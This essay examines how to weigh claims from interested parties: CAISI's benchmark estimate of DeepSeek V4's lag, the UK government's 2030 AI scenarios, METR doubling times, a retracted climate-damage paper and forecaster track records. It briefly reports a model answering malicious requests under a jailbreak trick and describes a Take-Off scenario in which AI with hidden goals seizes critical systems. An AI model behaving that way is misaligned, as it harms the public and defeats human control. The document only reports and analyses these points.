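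Readers have to take PortBench on trust because CAISI built it and keeps it private. That makes it useful as a held-out test, but outsiders, including DeepSeek, whose model scored 44% on it, can't check it for faults. PortBench has only a tenth of the weight, though, and a reader who distrusts secret tests could ignore it and still find V4 well behind. Without it, V4's deficit to Opus 4.6 in the simple average falls from 7.7 points to 6.6.

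The choice of tests deserves more suspicion than the secrecy. CAISI gives each domain equal weight, so the hacking puzzles and ARC-AGI-2, each the only test in its domain, together make up 40% of the total. ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, counts as much as the whole mathematics domain. The result therefore depends on how CAISI divided the subject into domains. The cyber score is also less certain than the others, because CAISI ran only some of the tasks on V4 and used its statistical model to estimate the 32%.

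CAISI says it committed to the suite in advance and didn't choose tests by their results. That would rule out dropping the tests on which V4 did well, but not designing a suite on which Chinese models were likely to do badly. The suite also changes between evaluations. When CAISI evaluated another Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking, in late 2025, it used eight tests, only four of which were among the nine for V4. The three tests on which V4 trailed Opus 4.6 most were all new. By July 2026, in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the suite no longer included ARC-AGI-2 or covered abstract reasoning.

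An evaluator can have innocent reasons to replace tests. For example, MMLU-Pro, which CAISI dropped, barely distinguished the models in the late-2025 evaluation, which all scored between 85% and 91%. But because the test suites differ, V4's 8 months isn't directly comparable with the roughly 6 months that CAISI's July results imply for GLM-5.2.

### The US government's stake

CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology in the US Department of Commerce, published its first evaluation of DeepSeek's models in September 2025. It would have been awkward for CAISI to report that DeepSeek had caught up. CAISI did the evaluation in response to an instruction in President Trump's AI Action Plan to study Chinese models, and the announcement described CAISI as a key part of efforts to advance American leadership. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the evaluation as a comparison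 of "American vs. adversary AI", said it was clear that "American AI dominates", and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted".

Lutnick's words are good evidence that the government had a stake in the findings, but they don't help much in judging the measurements. CAISI had compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 tests. It found that DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests under a common trick for getting round safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models. A reader can accept the 94% figure and still doubt that such a gap makes foreign AI dangerous to rely on. CAISI's announcements about Kimi K2 Thinking and V4 were much plainer and quoted no politicians.

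It is also not obvious which result the government would prefer. In *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026), published by the think tank the Council on Foreign Relations, Chris McGuire took V4's lag as a sign that US limits on chip exports were working. He also argued that closing loopholes could extend the US lead from months to years. An official could cite a large lag to defend the current policy or a small one to call for tougher limits.

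Some of CAISI's findings go against the message that American AI dominates. In July it judged the Chinese model GLM-5.2 similar in hacking ability to Opus 4.6, which was only four months older. The UK AI Security Institute reached the same conclusion about GLM-5.2 on its shorter cyber tasks. This is some confirmation, but the two institutes work together. Later that month they published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test of another Chinese model, and CAISI runs some of its tests on the British institute's software.

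CAISI's findings on cost also changed. In September 2025 it reported that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance. In May 2026 it found that V4 was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, on five of seven tests. Across the seven tests, V4 ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive.

GPT-5.4 mini was the only American model in that second comparison. CAISI wanted a model of similar capability and price to V4, so it excluded those that did significantly worse on public tests or cost significantly more per token. An obvious objection to the price filter is that it removed the expensive models against which V4 would have saved buyers the most. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* used no such filter. It compared Opus 4.5 and V4 on cyber tasks that both solved every time, and put the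 cost per task at $12.50 for Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for V4.

CAISI's filter makes sense for a buyer who wants the cheapest adequate model and wouldn't consider expensive ones. Filtering by performance may even have helped DeepSeek, by removing cheap American models that did worse on public tests. But comparing V4 with one small model can't show how its costs compare with those of American models in general.

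### Other estimates of the lag

Two organisations outside this dispute produced figures that look comparable. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had lagged closed ones by an average of 4 months since January 2026. UK AISI put the lag at 4 to 7 months for leading open-weight models on cyber tasks. The estimates cover different models and different subjects:

| Estimate | Lag | Models | What the tests cover |
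|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 3–6 months | V4 | Reasoning |
| CAISI | About 8 months | V4 | Five domains |
| Epoch AI | 4 months on average | Best open-weight models since January 2026 | General capability |
| UK AISI | 4–7 months | V4 and GLM-5.2 | Cyber |

Epoch AI's figure is an average over several models, so V4 could be well above or below it. Both ends of the British range come from a different model, GLM-5.2. On short cyber tasks, V4 matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. On the simulated 32-step network attack that the institute also used to test Claude Mythos Preview, V4 did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5. That model was seven months older and not a leading model even when it was released, so V4 was more than seven months behind the leading models on this test. The institute gives this result less weight because it has fewer such simulations, and it says its set-up probably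 underrated open models slightly.

Results depend on what is measured, even when the publisher stays the same. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page listing its research, puts the lag of open-weight models at 6 to 7 months on cyber in October 2026, compared with the 4 months Epoch found for general capability in May.

A lag in months is also different from a gap in ability. All these estimates measure how old a closed model is when an open one catches up with it. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) points out that they don't show how far ahead the best closed model is now. On one index, GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, but the newest closed model was well ahead of both. Epoch AI's average lag of 4 months corresponded to a gap of 8 points on its index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months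 apart.

A single score can give more than one estimate of how far a model lags. A commenter on *How far behind are open models* applied the post's method to V4's 46% on ARC-AGI-2. Closed models had passed the highest thresholds below that score about five months earlier, and some lower thresholds eight or nine months earlier. One of the post's authors agreed, though CAISI's test settings differed from those used for the official scores.

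### Do opposed stakes bracket the truth?

The true lag may not lie between DeepSeek's and the US government's figures, in the range of 3 to 8 months, even if DeepSeek would like the lag to look small and the government would like it to look large.

When a developer and a government prefer opposite results, their estimates can bracket the truth. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each publisher's stake shifts its estimate by 2 months in the direction it prefers, and that ordinary error adds a random amount with a standard deviation of 2 months. Each estimate then falls on the expected side of the truth 84% of the time, and if their errors are independent, both do 71% of the time. With no bias, both would fall on those sides only 25% of the time. If the stakes shifted each estimate by 4 months, the truth would lie between the estimates 95% of the time, but the range would be about twice as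 wide and so would tell the reader less.

The argument works only if both publishers are estimating the same quantity. DeepSeek's estimate of a 3 to 6 month lag is for reasoning and CAISI's estimate of 8 months is for five domains, so they could both be right. In that case, they don't bracket a single true lag, and their average would be the lag for an arbitrary mix of subjects.

The reader must also be right about the direction of each publisher's bias. Neither direction is certain, because DeepSeek's estimate was slightly less flattering than its own reasoning scores, and the US government could use either answer.

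Finally, the two estimates must not share a large error. Suppose both sets of tests understate the real lag by 3 months. In the first example, with shifts of 2 months, the chance that the truth lies between the two estimates falls from 71% to 31%, because CAISI's figure would usually be too low as well. The tests could easily share such an error. *How far behind are open models* guesses that the lag in real work is larger than even private tests show, since all developers train on tasks that resemble tests and the big closed developers learn more from paying customers. It says this is mostly speculation, but its estimate of 8 to 10 months on private tests already extends past the top of the bracket, and it comes from people with no obvious stake in the rivalry between DeepSeek and Washington.

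The range between the two estimates is therefore a weak guide to how far V4 lags. CAISI's 8 months is the better estimate for unfamiliar problems, because held-out tests support it and an analysis of other data found a similar lag. For competition mathematics, it is reasonable to rely on DeepSeek's figure, since CAISI's own maths scores agree with it.

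## Does a government-endorsed scenario deserve more trust than a developer's evaluation?

In June 2026, the UK Government Office for Science released five scenarios for AI in 2030. Thirteen government bodies took part in the workshops behind them, sixteen outside experts advised on or reviewed the work, and the Office had no model to sell. Those are good reasons to use the scenarios for planning, but weak reasons to think that any of the five will happen, or to believe a company's claim more firmly because officials have repeated it.

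### How the Office built the scenarios

The Office developed its method in 2023 with more than 70 experts. It chose five uncertainties that could shape the future of AI: capability, access, safety, adoption and geopolitics. For each, it described two plausible extremes for 2030, which gives 32 combinations. The team compared every outcome with every other and discarded implausible or incoherent combinations. That left 13, and the experts voted for the five they thought most diverse and informative.

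For the 2026 edition, the Office made job losses a separate uncertainty from adoption, bringing the total to six, and scored each one from 1 to 5. It rewrote the stories and the evidence behind them, using desk research, workshops and peer review.

| Scenario | AI progress | What happens by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Slows | Organisations limit what AI may do, few people lose their jobs, and AI shares fall in 2028 |
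| Open Frontier | Slows | Open-weight models nearly catch up with closed ones, which spreads both the benefits and the misuse |
| Augmented Growth | Continues | AI could do most remote work, but people stay involved and the economy booms |
| Transformation Economy | Continues | AI replaces many office workers, and most of the profits go abroad |
| Take-Off | Accelerates | AI outperforms experts at almost everything, and systems with hidden goals gain control of critical systems |

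The experts in 2023 voted for a varied set of scenarios, so a scenario's inclusion among the five doesn't mean that anyone thought it likely. Two of the five are slowdown scenarios, but that doesn't give a slowdown a 40% chance. The Office added Augmented Growth in this edition partly to balance risks with opportunities, so its inclusion isn't a sign that the outlook has improved.

The Office declined to estimate likelihoods, which is reasonable for whole scenarios. Six uncertainties with five possible scores each allow 15,625 combinations, though many make little sense. Even if a scenario had a 50% chance of being right about each uncertainty, independently of the others, it would have only a 1.6% chance of being right about all six. Probabilities for the three rates of progress would have been more useful, but the Office doesn't give those either.

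### What the government's name covers

A line at the top of the document reads "This is not a statement of policy." Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, writes in the foreword that the scenarios are not predictions, but she hopes departments will use them as "a shared baseline for cross-government thinking". She therefore endorses them as a planning tool, and a department can use them without believing that any of them will happen.

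That limit is easy to overlook. Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026), a news article for civil servants, reported that "the government expects" the market for the most advanced AI to remain highly concentrated. The Office had written that the market "is expected to" remain so, without specifying who expected it, so the journalist's reading is understandable. Anyone who expects a concentrated market must also think part of the Open Frontier scenario unlikely, because in it many companies and countries compete to build the best models.

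When the Department of Health and Social Care adapted the scenarios for its own planning, it treated highly capable AI as a baseline assumption because it thought the important question was how the UK would use such systems. It kept Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off and left out both slowdown scenarios. The Government Office for Science published this adaptation as a worked example. Preparing for the most disruptive cases makes sense, but a health service that tests its plans only against those cases won't learn how the plans would hold up if AI progress slows.

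The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, gives its scenarios a weaker endorsement. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) describes four scenarios, in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates, and assigns them no probabilities. The OECD asks readers not to report the paper as the official view of the organisation or its members, and describes working papers as preliminary research whose opinions belong to the authors. On its website, however, it presents the scenarios as "a baseline for analysing future developments". The OECD therefore also offers its scenarios for planning, but without a senior official's recommendation.

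The two documents disagree about how little AI might improve. Hobbs and colleagues, writing for the OECD with evidence up to October 2025, concluded that a plateau at roughly the current level was plausible. The Government Office for Science states that capabilities "will continue to increase", and even its lowest score for capability means systems substantially better than those of 2026. The Office had newer evidence, but continued progress so far doesn't rule out a plateau that starts next year. A department that took the British scenarios as the full range would miss the possibility of a plateau, which Hobbs and colleagues thought worth planning for.

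### Checking a score and checking a scenario

Another team can rerun a developer's test, as the US government did with DeepSeek's, but nobody can rerun a scenario. Waiting until 2030 won't settle whether the scenario was good either, because the Office left out new UK government policies so that departments could test theirs against a background that didn't include them. If Transformation Economy correctly describes what would happen without new policies, but ministers read it and act to prevent the job losses, it will look wrong in 2030.

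Readers can still check whether a scenario is coherent, plausible and useful. At least one score is inconsistent: access to AI models scores 3 in the Slow Burn story but 2 in an annex. The difference hardly matters to a planner, but it got through peer review. Plausibility depends on the evidence, which readers can trace. There is little evidence on whether the scenarios are useful. The Office reports that departments have used the earlier scenarios widely and keep asking for them, but that doesn't show that the scenarios improved anyone's decisions.

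The best argument for trusting the official document is that a wide range of people reviewed it, whereas a developer can publish a benchmark score without anyone else's agreement. The workshops included the Treasury, the Ministry of Defence and the AI Security Institute (AISI), and the outside experts came from universities, think tanks and industry. Leaving out an important possible future is one of the worst mistakes a scenario team can make, and people with different jobs are more likely to notice the omission.

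Two of the sixteen outside experts, Shane Legg of Google DeepMind and Francesca Rossi of IBM, worked for companies that develop AI. They know the technology, and their employers have a stake in how governments see it. The Office says the listed experts reviewed the work "and/or" gave advice, so a reader can't tell whether Legg and Rossi did one or both. It adds that the document doesn't necessarily reflect the experts' views. The list is evidence that the Office consulted people in the industry, but not that Google DeepMind or IBM agreed with the result.

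Although the government has no product to sell, it has an interest in defending its policies. None of the five scenarios includes a new British policy, so none could show one wasting money or making things worse. The Office's headline finding that AI could cause serious harm "without government intervention" may well be true, but scenarios without any intervention can't show that intervening would help. The Office also expects AI to become the main source of growth in British productivity, which suits a government that wants businesses to adopt it.

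When a developer publishes a score, readers can infer that the company stands by the number, but not that it published its bad results too. They can infer from the government's endorsement of the scenarios that many informed people considered them and that the chief scientific adviser thinks departments should plan with them. That endorsement doesn't make a scenario likely or improve the accuracy of a number the Office took from another source.

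### From Anthropic's announcement to a government page

The government gathered some of the document's evidence itself. The figure that about one in four British firms uses AI comes from official surveys, which no developer could run. AISI also studied more than 1,000 public servers that connect AI systems to outside tools and, in finance, increasingly saw new ones that let AI take consequential actions such as transferring assets. On these claims, the government deserves as much trust as any competent measurer.

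Much of the rest comes from the industry and the organisations that study it. The Government Office for Science lists eleven publications by Anthropic and five by OpenAI, as well as work by Epoch AI and METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do. It also cites some company claims indirectly. Its source for ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users is an article on the news site TechCrunch, headed "Sam Altman says ChatGPT has hit 800m weekly active users". Altman runs OpenAI, so the figure is still the company's own count.

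Borrowed figures also go out of date. Citing Epoch AI's work from 2025, the Office states that an equally capable open-weight model appears around three months after a closed one. By the time the scenarios came out, Epoch's average had risen to four months, and the US government had estimated V4's lag at eight months.

The Office usually makes clear whose claim it is repeating. For instance, it writes that Anthropic "reported" a Chinese espionage campaign that AI had largely automated. It was less careful with a claim about dangerous models that dates from May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3.

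Those safeguards are meant to stop people from stealing the model or using it to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) defines the danger threshold as the ability to "significantly assist" people with a basic technical background in obtaining, producing or deploying such weapons. Opus 4 had done clearly better than its predecessor on some related tasks, and some outside testers found it different in kind from any model they had tried. Anthropic hadn't established that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, but it adopted the safeguards as a precaution because it couldn't rule out the need for them. In its shorter announcement, Anthropic said it might remove them if the model turned out to be below the threshold.

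A year later, the Government Office for Science cited Anthropic's announcement about Opus 4 as evidence of AI systems "crossing critical thresholds in 2025, having been found to" substantially raise the risk of severe misuse. The Office presented Anthropic's precaution as a finding. Later models may have justified the stronger wording, but the Office cites only the Opus 4 announcement.

The change matters because a precaution is much weaker evidence than a finding. Suppose, with invented rates, that a cautious company would add the safeguards to 90% of models above the threshold and 50% of those below it. The likelihood ratio is 1.8, so a reader who started at even odds should be 64% confident that the model is above the threshold. If the company would announce a finding for 90% of models above the threshold and 10% of those below it, the ratio is 9 and the reader should be 90% confident.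 A reader who trusted the official wording would therefore be too confident, and would have done better to read Anthropic's own account. Distrusting Anthropic because of its stake wouldn't have helped, since the exaggeration came from the official wording.

### A doubling time of seven months

The Office's figure for the speed of AI progress has a similar problem. In an annex, the Office states that the length of task AI can complete "is doubling approximately every 7 months". This figure comes from METR's estimates of each model's time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a model with a 50% horizon of two hours should succeed half the time on tasks that take a human expert two hours.

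Seven months was METR's estimate for the whole period since 2019. In January 2026, METR (2026) published new estimates with a larger set of tasks, and the doubling time turned out to depend heavily on the starting year:

| Models included | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, updated tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

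The Office's introduction contradicts its annex. The introduction, also citing METR, reports that the horizon grew from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. That is a 180-fold increase, or seven and a half doublings in 23 months, so each doubling took about three months. At the annex's rate of one doubling every seven months, the horizon would have reached only 39 minutes.

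A doubling time of three months is probably too fast to use as a general rule. METR estimates a time horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, so the horizon had barely changed in the year before the Office's starting point. Measured from GPT-4, the same 12 hours implies a doubling every four and a half months. The 89-day estimate also covers a short period, and before METR changed its tasks, the estimate was 109 days. The data on the longest tasks is weak too, because METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that should take eight hours or more and estimated the times for the rest. METR now warns that horizons above 16 hours are unreliable.

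The choice of growth rate affects how to interpret the scenarios. In the Office's middle trajectory, where progress "continues", AI can complete tasks by 2030 in fields such as software that might take an experienced person a month or more. If task length doubles every seven months, simple extrapolation from twelve hours reaches a working month of 168 hours by spring 2028. Doubling every 131 days moves that date to mid-2027, and doubling every 89 days moves it to January 2027. Even the slowest of these rates reaches a month well before 2030.

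The Office has good reason to warn that its scenarios don't simply extend one benchmark. METR's tasks are mostly well-defined software problems, and succeeding half the time isn't enough for most jobs. But a planner who read only the annex would mistake a doubling every seven months for progress continuing at its recent rate, when it would be a slowdown.

### Counting one measurement twice

Hobbs and colleagues also use the seven-month doubling time in the OECD paper. Both the OECD and British government documents took the figure from METR, so they don't independently confirm it, although seeing it in both might make a reader more confident in it.

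The two sets of scenarios share more than this number. Hobbs, who drafted the OECD paper, is among the British document's sixteen outside experts, and the Office lists his paper as a reference. The British delegation and an AISI researcher had contributed to the OECD paper. Both documents use the same words to describe a future in which robots handle "complex tasks in dynamic real-world environments in many industries and roles". This overlap isn't improper, since governments should learn from each other's work, but it means that where the two documents agree, the agreement often reflects the judgement of a single group.

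Reports with a shared origin rest on the same data or source, and the likelihood ratio shows the cost of ignoring this. Suppose a measurement has a ratio of 5 in favour of some claim. A reader who starts at even odds should then be 83% confident. Next, an official document cites the measurement. Officials sometimes notice a bad measurement and leave it out, so suppose they would cite this one 60% of the time if the claim were true and 50% of the time if it were false. The citation has a ratio of 0.60/0.50, or 1.2, and the reader's odds become

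1 × 5 × 1.2 = 6, or 86%

A reader who mistakes the citation for a second, independent measurement multiplies by 5 again:

1 × 5 × 5 = 25, or 96%

The first reader allows a 14% chance of being wrong and the second only 4%. A third document that repeats the same number would raise the second reader's confidence to 99%.

The ratio of 1.2 is invented, and the right value depends on what the officials did. If they copied the number without looking into it, the ratio is 1. If AISI had repeated the measurement on its own tasks, its result could deserve a ratio as high as the original's. Readers can often tell which happened by checking whether the page includes new data. If the page only cites the original result, its publisher's name should add very little trust.

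Double counting does more harm if the measurement turns out to be worthless. A reader who understood that the citation and the measurement shared an origin returns to 50% confidence, because the citation is worthless without the measurement. A reader who counted the citation as independent evidence removes only one factor of 5 and remains 83% confident. Central banks' climate scenarios have put readers in this position.

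### The central banks and the retracted paper

The Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS), a group of 147 central banks and financial supervisors, publishes scenarios that help its members and private banks think about climate risk. The fifth set, from November 2024, used a new damage function, which converts changes in the climate into economic losses. The function came from a *Nature* paper by Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK). According to Carbon Tracker, a think tank, the new scenarios put losses at 15% of global GDP by 2050 with 2°C of warming, three times the network's earlier estimates.

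*Nature* published two critiques of the paper in August 2025. One found that the results depended heavily on Uzbekistan, whose economic data contained errors. The other argued that the paper might understate its uncertainty because it ignored correlations between regions. Neighbouring regions tend to share weather and economic shocks, so treating each one as separate evidence counts some of the same information more than once.

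The NGFS (2024) then told users, on the page where it had published the scenarios, that the authors had revised their analysis "with limited impacts on results". The revision had not yet been peer reviewed. *Nature* retracted the paper on 3 December. In a statement that PIK (2025) sent to the news site Retraction Watch (2025), the authors broadly accepted the criticisms and described their changes as "too substantial for a correction", but maintained that their qualitative conclusions still held. Both descriptions of the revision could be accurate, because large changes to data and methods can leave the final estimate much the same. But a user who had read only the NGFS notice would have had little warning of a retraction.

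The backing of the network's 147 members was weaker evidence for the damage estimate than a reader might have assumed. PIK, where the paper's authors worked, was also one of five institutions in the consortium that helped the network build its scenarios, as Ju, Anz and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Note on key assumptions of NGFS long-term scenarios Phase V*. That doesn't show favouritism, but it makes the network's choice of the paper less independent. A bank might have seen the 15% figure in *Nature*, in the scenarios and in a supervisor's guidance, but all three would have come from the same estimate.

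Critics had asked why the network relied on one paper. In *Too Big to Fail*, Pielke cites a study that tried 800 plausible damage functions and got results ranging from large economic gains to large losses. In its statement on the retraction, the NGFS (2025) said it chose the formula because it covered more features of the climate than average temperature and took a middle position on how long climate shocks hold back growth. It added that it had documented the formula's limits and that its scenarios "are not forecasts". But a bank that enters a 15% loss into a calculation needs that number to be roughly right, whether or not the publisher calls it a forecast.

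The retraction affected only part of the scenarios. The network's short-term scenarios and most of its projections about the shift to clean energy did not use the formula. Ju and colleagues traced the formula through the whole set and list the outputs that used it, so users could discard those results and keep the others. The NGFS promised a new method and advice from an independent scientific committee for the next edition, due at the end of 2026.

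Losing the paper also isn't evidence that climate change will do little economic damage, as EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn't broken* points out in discussing the dispute over the true figure. A reader who relied on the 15% should use the other studies' findings instead, though those disagree widely.

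## How much can a forecaster's reputation tell us?

Goldman thought track records might be the best evidence a layperson can get about an expert. Most readers know a forecaster's reputation rather than their record, and a reputation can rest on one memorable success. Checking the record requires a fair scoring rule and, usually, many forecasts whose outcomes are known.

### Scoring a record

A common rule for scoring probabilities is the Brier score. For each event, take the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Square the differences and average them. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and lower scores are better. Here are three invented forecasters on the same five events:

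| Event | Happened? | Ana | Ben | Cal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 90% | 100% | 50% |
| 2 | Yes | 80% | 100% | 50% |
| 3 | No | 70% | 100% | 50% |
| 4 | Yes | 60% | 100% | 50% |
| 5 | No | 20% | 0% | 50% |
| Brier score | | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

Ana and Ben each favored the correct outcome for four events out of five. Ben scores worse because he was certain about the one he got wrong.

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters expect to do best by stating what they really believe. If a forecaster believes an event has probability q but states p, her expected score is

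q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

Part of a forecaster's expected score is outside her control, and the rest is smallest when she reports the probability she believes. If she thinks an event is 70% likely, she can expect a score of 0.21 if she reports 70% and 0.30 if she reports 100%, where lower is better. If the rule didn't square the errors, she could expect 0.42 for reporting 70% and 0.30 for reporting 100%, so it would reward exaggeration.

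Scores are comparable only when forecasters answer similar questions. Anyone can get close to 0 by predicting that the sun will rise.

### How many forecasts it takes

Suppose a reader wants to know whether a forecaster is right 80% of the time or 70% of the time. A correct forecast is 0.8/0.7 times as likely from the better forecaster, and a wrong one is 0.2/0.3 times as likely. Each forecast multiplies the reader's odds by one of these ratios, so it is easier to add their logarithms. If the forecaster really is right 80% of the time, each forecast adds on average

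0.8 × ln(0.8/0.7) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.3) = 0.0257

For a record to favour 80% accuracy over 70% by 20 to 1, the total log-likelihood ratio must reach ln 20, or about 3.00. An 80% forecaster adds about 0.0257 per forecast on average, so reaching that total takes about 116 independent forecasts. Even then, luck would make an 80% forecaster's record fit 70% better in roughly one case in nine.

Large differences take far fewer forecasts to detect. About 16 are enough to distinguish the 80% forecaster from a coin flipper, while distinguishing an 80% forecaster from a 75% forecaster takes about 428. These figures assume that the forecasts succeed or fail independently. Ten predictions that all depend on the same recession provide closer to one prediction's worth of evidence than ten.

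Few publishers make enough forecasts for such a test. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months, so it would need nearly twelve years to make 116. It has graded 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. That is a hit rate of 48%, with a 95% interval of about 36% to 60% from sampling error alone. Readers also can't infer much about skill from the rate unless they know how bold the predictions were.

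Telling two forecasters of similar skill apart takes a long record, but confusing them does limited harm. If one is right 80% of the time and the other 70%, a reader who starts at even odds on a yes-or-no question should be 80% confident in the first one's answer and 70% confident in the second's. A reader who can't tell which forecaster gave the answer should be 75% confident, which is only five points from either figure. Mistaking a coin flipper for an expert is much worse, but a short record is often enough to prevent that.

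### Governments that expect too much

Official forecasters have produced enough numbers to study. Frankel (2011), in *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications*, compared governments' forecasts with what happened in 33 countries, 26 of them European. He had about 400 budget forecasts for one year ahead, 300 for two years and 179 for three. On average, governments were too optimistic about both their budgets and economic growth:

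| Years ahead | Budget balance overestimated by | Growth overestimated by |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% of GDP | 0.4 points |
| 2 | 0.8% of GDP | 1.1 points |
| 3 | 1.5% of GDP | 1.8 points |

Governments have a stake in these forecasts, because a minister who expects a surplus doesn't need to raise taxes or cut spending. In 2001 the White House forecast surpluses of nearly $5 trillion over ten years, which helped it persuade Congress to cut taxes, but the outlook soon changed to a $5 trillion deficit.

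Honest mistakes could explain some of the bias. Many of the European three-year forecasts covered 2001 to 2009, so the global recession at the end of that period made many of them wrong at once. Governments may also have published budget targets that they then missed. But Frankel found that euro countries, which had promised to keep their deficits below 3% of GDP, were especially over-optimistic during booms. According to *Bias in Official Fiscal Forecasts*, a later paper, most euro countries kept forecasting deficits below that limit even while exceeding it, which is hard to explain by an unexpected recession.

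A predictable bias is easier to deal with than random error, because readers can correct for it. Someone who hears a government forecast 3% growth three years from now could subtract the average bias and expect about 1.2%. But the average doesn't fit every government. Chile, which had insulated its forecasters from political pressure, underestimated its growth by 0.8 points in one-year forecasts, and Canada, New Zealand and South Africa were too pessimistic about their budgets. American and British three-year budget forecasts were too optimistic by about 3% of GDP.

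The direction of a forecaster's bias can change over time. Frankel cites work by Auerbach, who found that the White House budget office tended to overestimate revenue from 1986 to 1993 and to underestimate it from 1993 to 1999. A reader who lowered the later forecasts to correct for the earlier bias would have made them less accurate.

### The Federal Reserve's lost advantage

The best-known evidence in favour of an official forecaster comes from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Romer and Romer (2000), in *Federal Reserve Information and the Behavior of Interest Rates*, concluded that the Fed knew a good deal about future inflation that commercial forecasters didn't. In an earlier version, *Federal Reserve Private Information and the Behavior of Interest Rates* (1996), they used the Fed staff's forecasts from 1965 to 1991 and three commercial sources, two of which were surveys of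 many forecasters. They estimated the equation

commercial forecaster's error = a + b × (Fed forecast − commercial forecast)

where the error is actual inflation minus the commercial forecast. If b is 0, the Fed's forecast adds nothing. If b is 1 and a is close to 0, the best strategy is to discard the commercial forecast and use the Fed's. For forecasts beyond the current quarter, b was mostly between 1 and 1.5. So when a commercial forecaster expected 4% inflation and the Fed expected 5%, a reader with both numbers should have expected at least 5%. The result held up when Romer and Romer left out the early 1980s, when the Fed had correctly predicted a sharp fall in inflation, and when they compared the Fed's forecast with a commercial one made a month later.

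Christina and David Romer thought the Federal Reserve's staff were better at interpreting information because the Fed spent far more on forecasting than any commercial firm. The staff also had different incentives from a finance ministry. They wrote for the committee that set interest rates, and the Fed kept their forecasts secret for five years, so an optimistic number couldn't help sell a policy to voters.

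The Fed's advantage over private forecasters shrank soon after the period Romer and Romer studied. In *Federal Reserve Information During the Great Moderation*, D'Agostino and Whelan (2008) compared the Fed with the median private forecaster up to 2001. They divided each one's average squared error by that of a naive forecast, which assumed that inflation would stay at its average for the past year and that growth would match its long-run average. A ratio below 1 means the forecaster was more accurate than the naive forecast.

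| Forecast | Fed, 1974–1991 | Private, 1974–1991 | Fed, 1992–2001 | Private, 1992–2001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation, current quarter | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.85 |
| Inflation, a year ahead | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 1.18 |
| Growth, current quarter | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Growth, a year ahead | 0.80 | 0.89 | 1.29 | 1.06 |

In the later period, the Fed's squared error in forecasting growth a year ahead was 29% larger than it would have been had the Fed always predicted the average. D'Agostino and Whelan concluded that the Fed kept its superiority only in forecasting inflation over very short horizons.

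That may be too harsh on the Fed's inflation forecasts. Their squared error a year ahead was still about a third smaller than the private forecasters'. D'Agostino and Whelan used a regression like Romer and Romer's, which ignores any constant bias. The weight on the Fed's forecast fell from 1.57 to a statistically insignificant 0.28, but with only 40 quarters of data, the regression could easily have missed a modest advantage.

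Later data are consistent with their conclusion. Hoesch, Rossi and Sekhposyan (2023), in *Has the Information Channel of Monetary Policy Disappeared?*, found much weaker evidence of a Fed advantage in recent years. Even the short-range advantage had gone in their analysis of forecasts from 1984 to 2015, and they linked this to the Fed's clearer public communication. If they are right, the Fed's staff may forecast as well as ever, and private forecasters have caught up by listening to them. Either way, a reader who still prefers the Fed's forecasts because of the 2000 paper is relying on an outdated record.

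### Forecasting to impress

Forecasters know that people are judging them, and this can change what they say. *The Strategy of Professional Forecasting* (Marco Ottaviani and Peter Norman Sørensen, 2006) models two ways this can happen.

In one model, a forecaster wants clients to think she is well informed. Suppose everyone expects 2% inflation, but her own research points to 4%, and she gives the two equal weight. Her honest forecast is 3%. Clients who assume she is honest will infer that her research pointed to 4%, and will later judge her by how close that was to actual inflation. Since she expects 3%, she wants them to think her research pointed to 3%, so she announces 2.5%. This is closer to the consensus than her honest forecast, and clients learn less from it than they think. If clients realize she does this, she can't fool them, but they can no longer rely on her exact number.

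Contests push forecasters away from the consensus. Suppose ten forecasters agree that inflation has a 60% chance of being 2%, a 20% chance of being 1% and a 20% chance of being 3%. The closest forecast wins a prize, and ties share it. If all ten say 2%, each gets 10% of the prize. A forecaster who switches to 3% has a 20% chance of winning the whole prize, which doubles her expected winnings. A proper scoring rule doesn't solve this problem if only the top score earns a reward, because a forecaster may accept a worse average score for a better chance of coming first.

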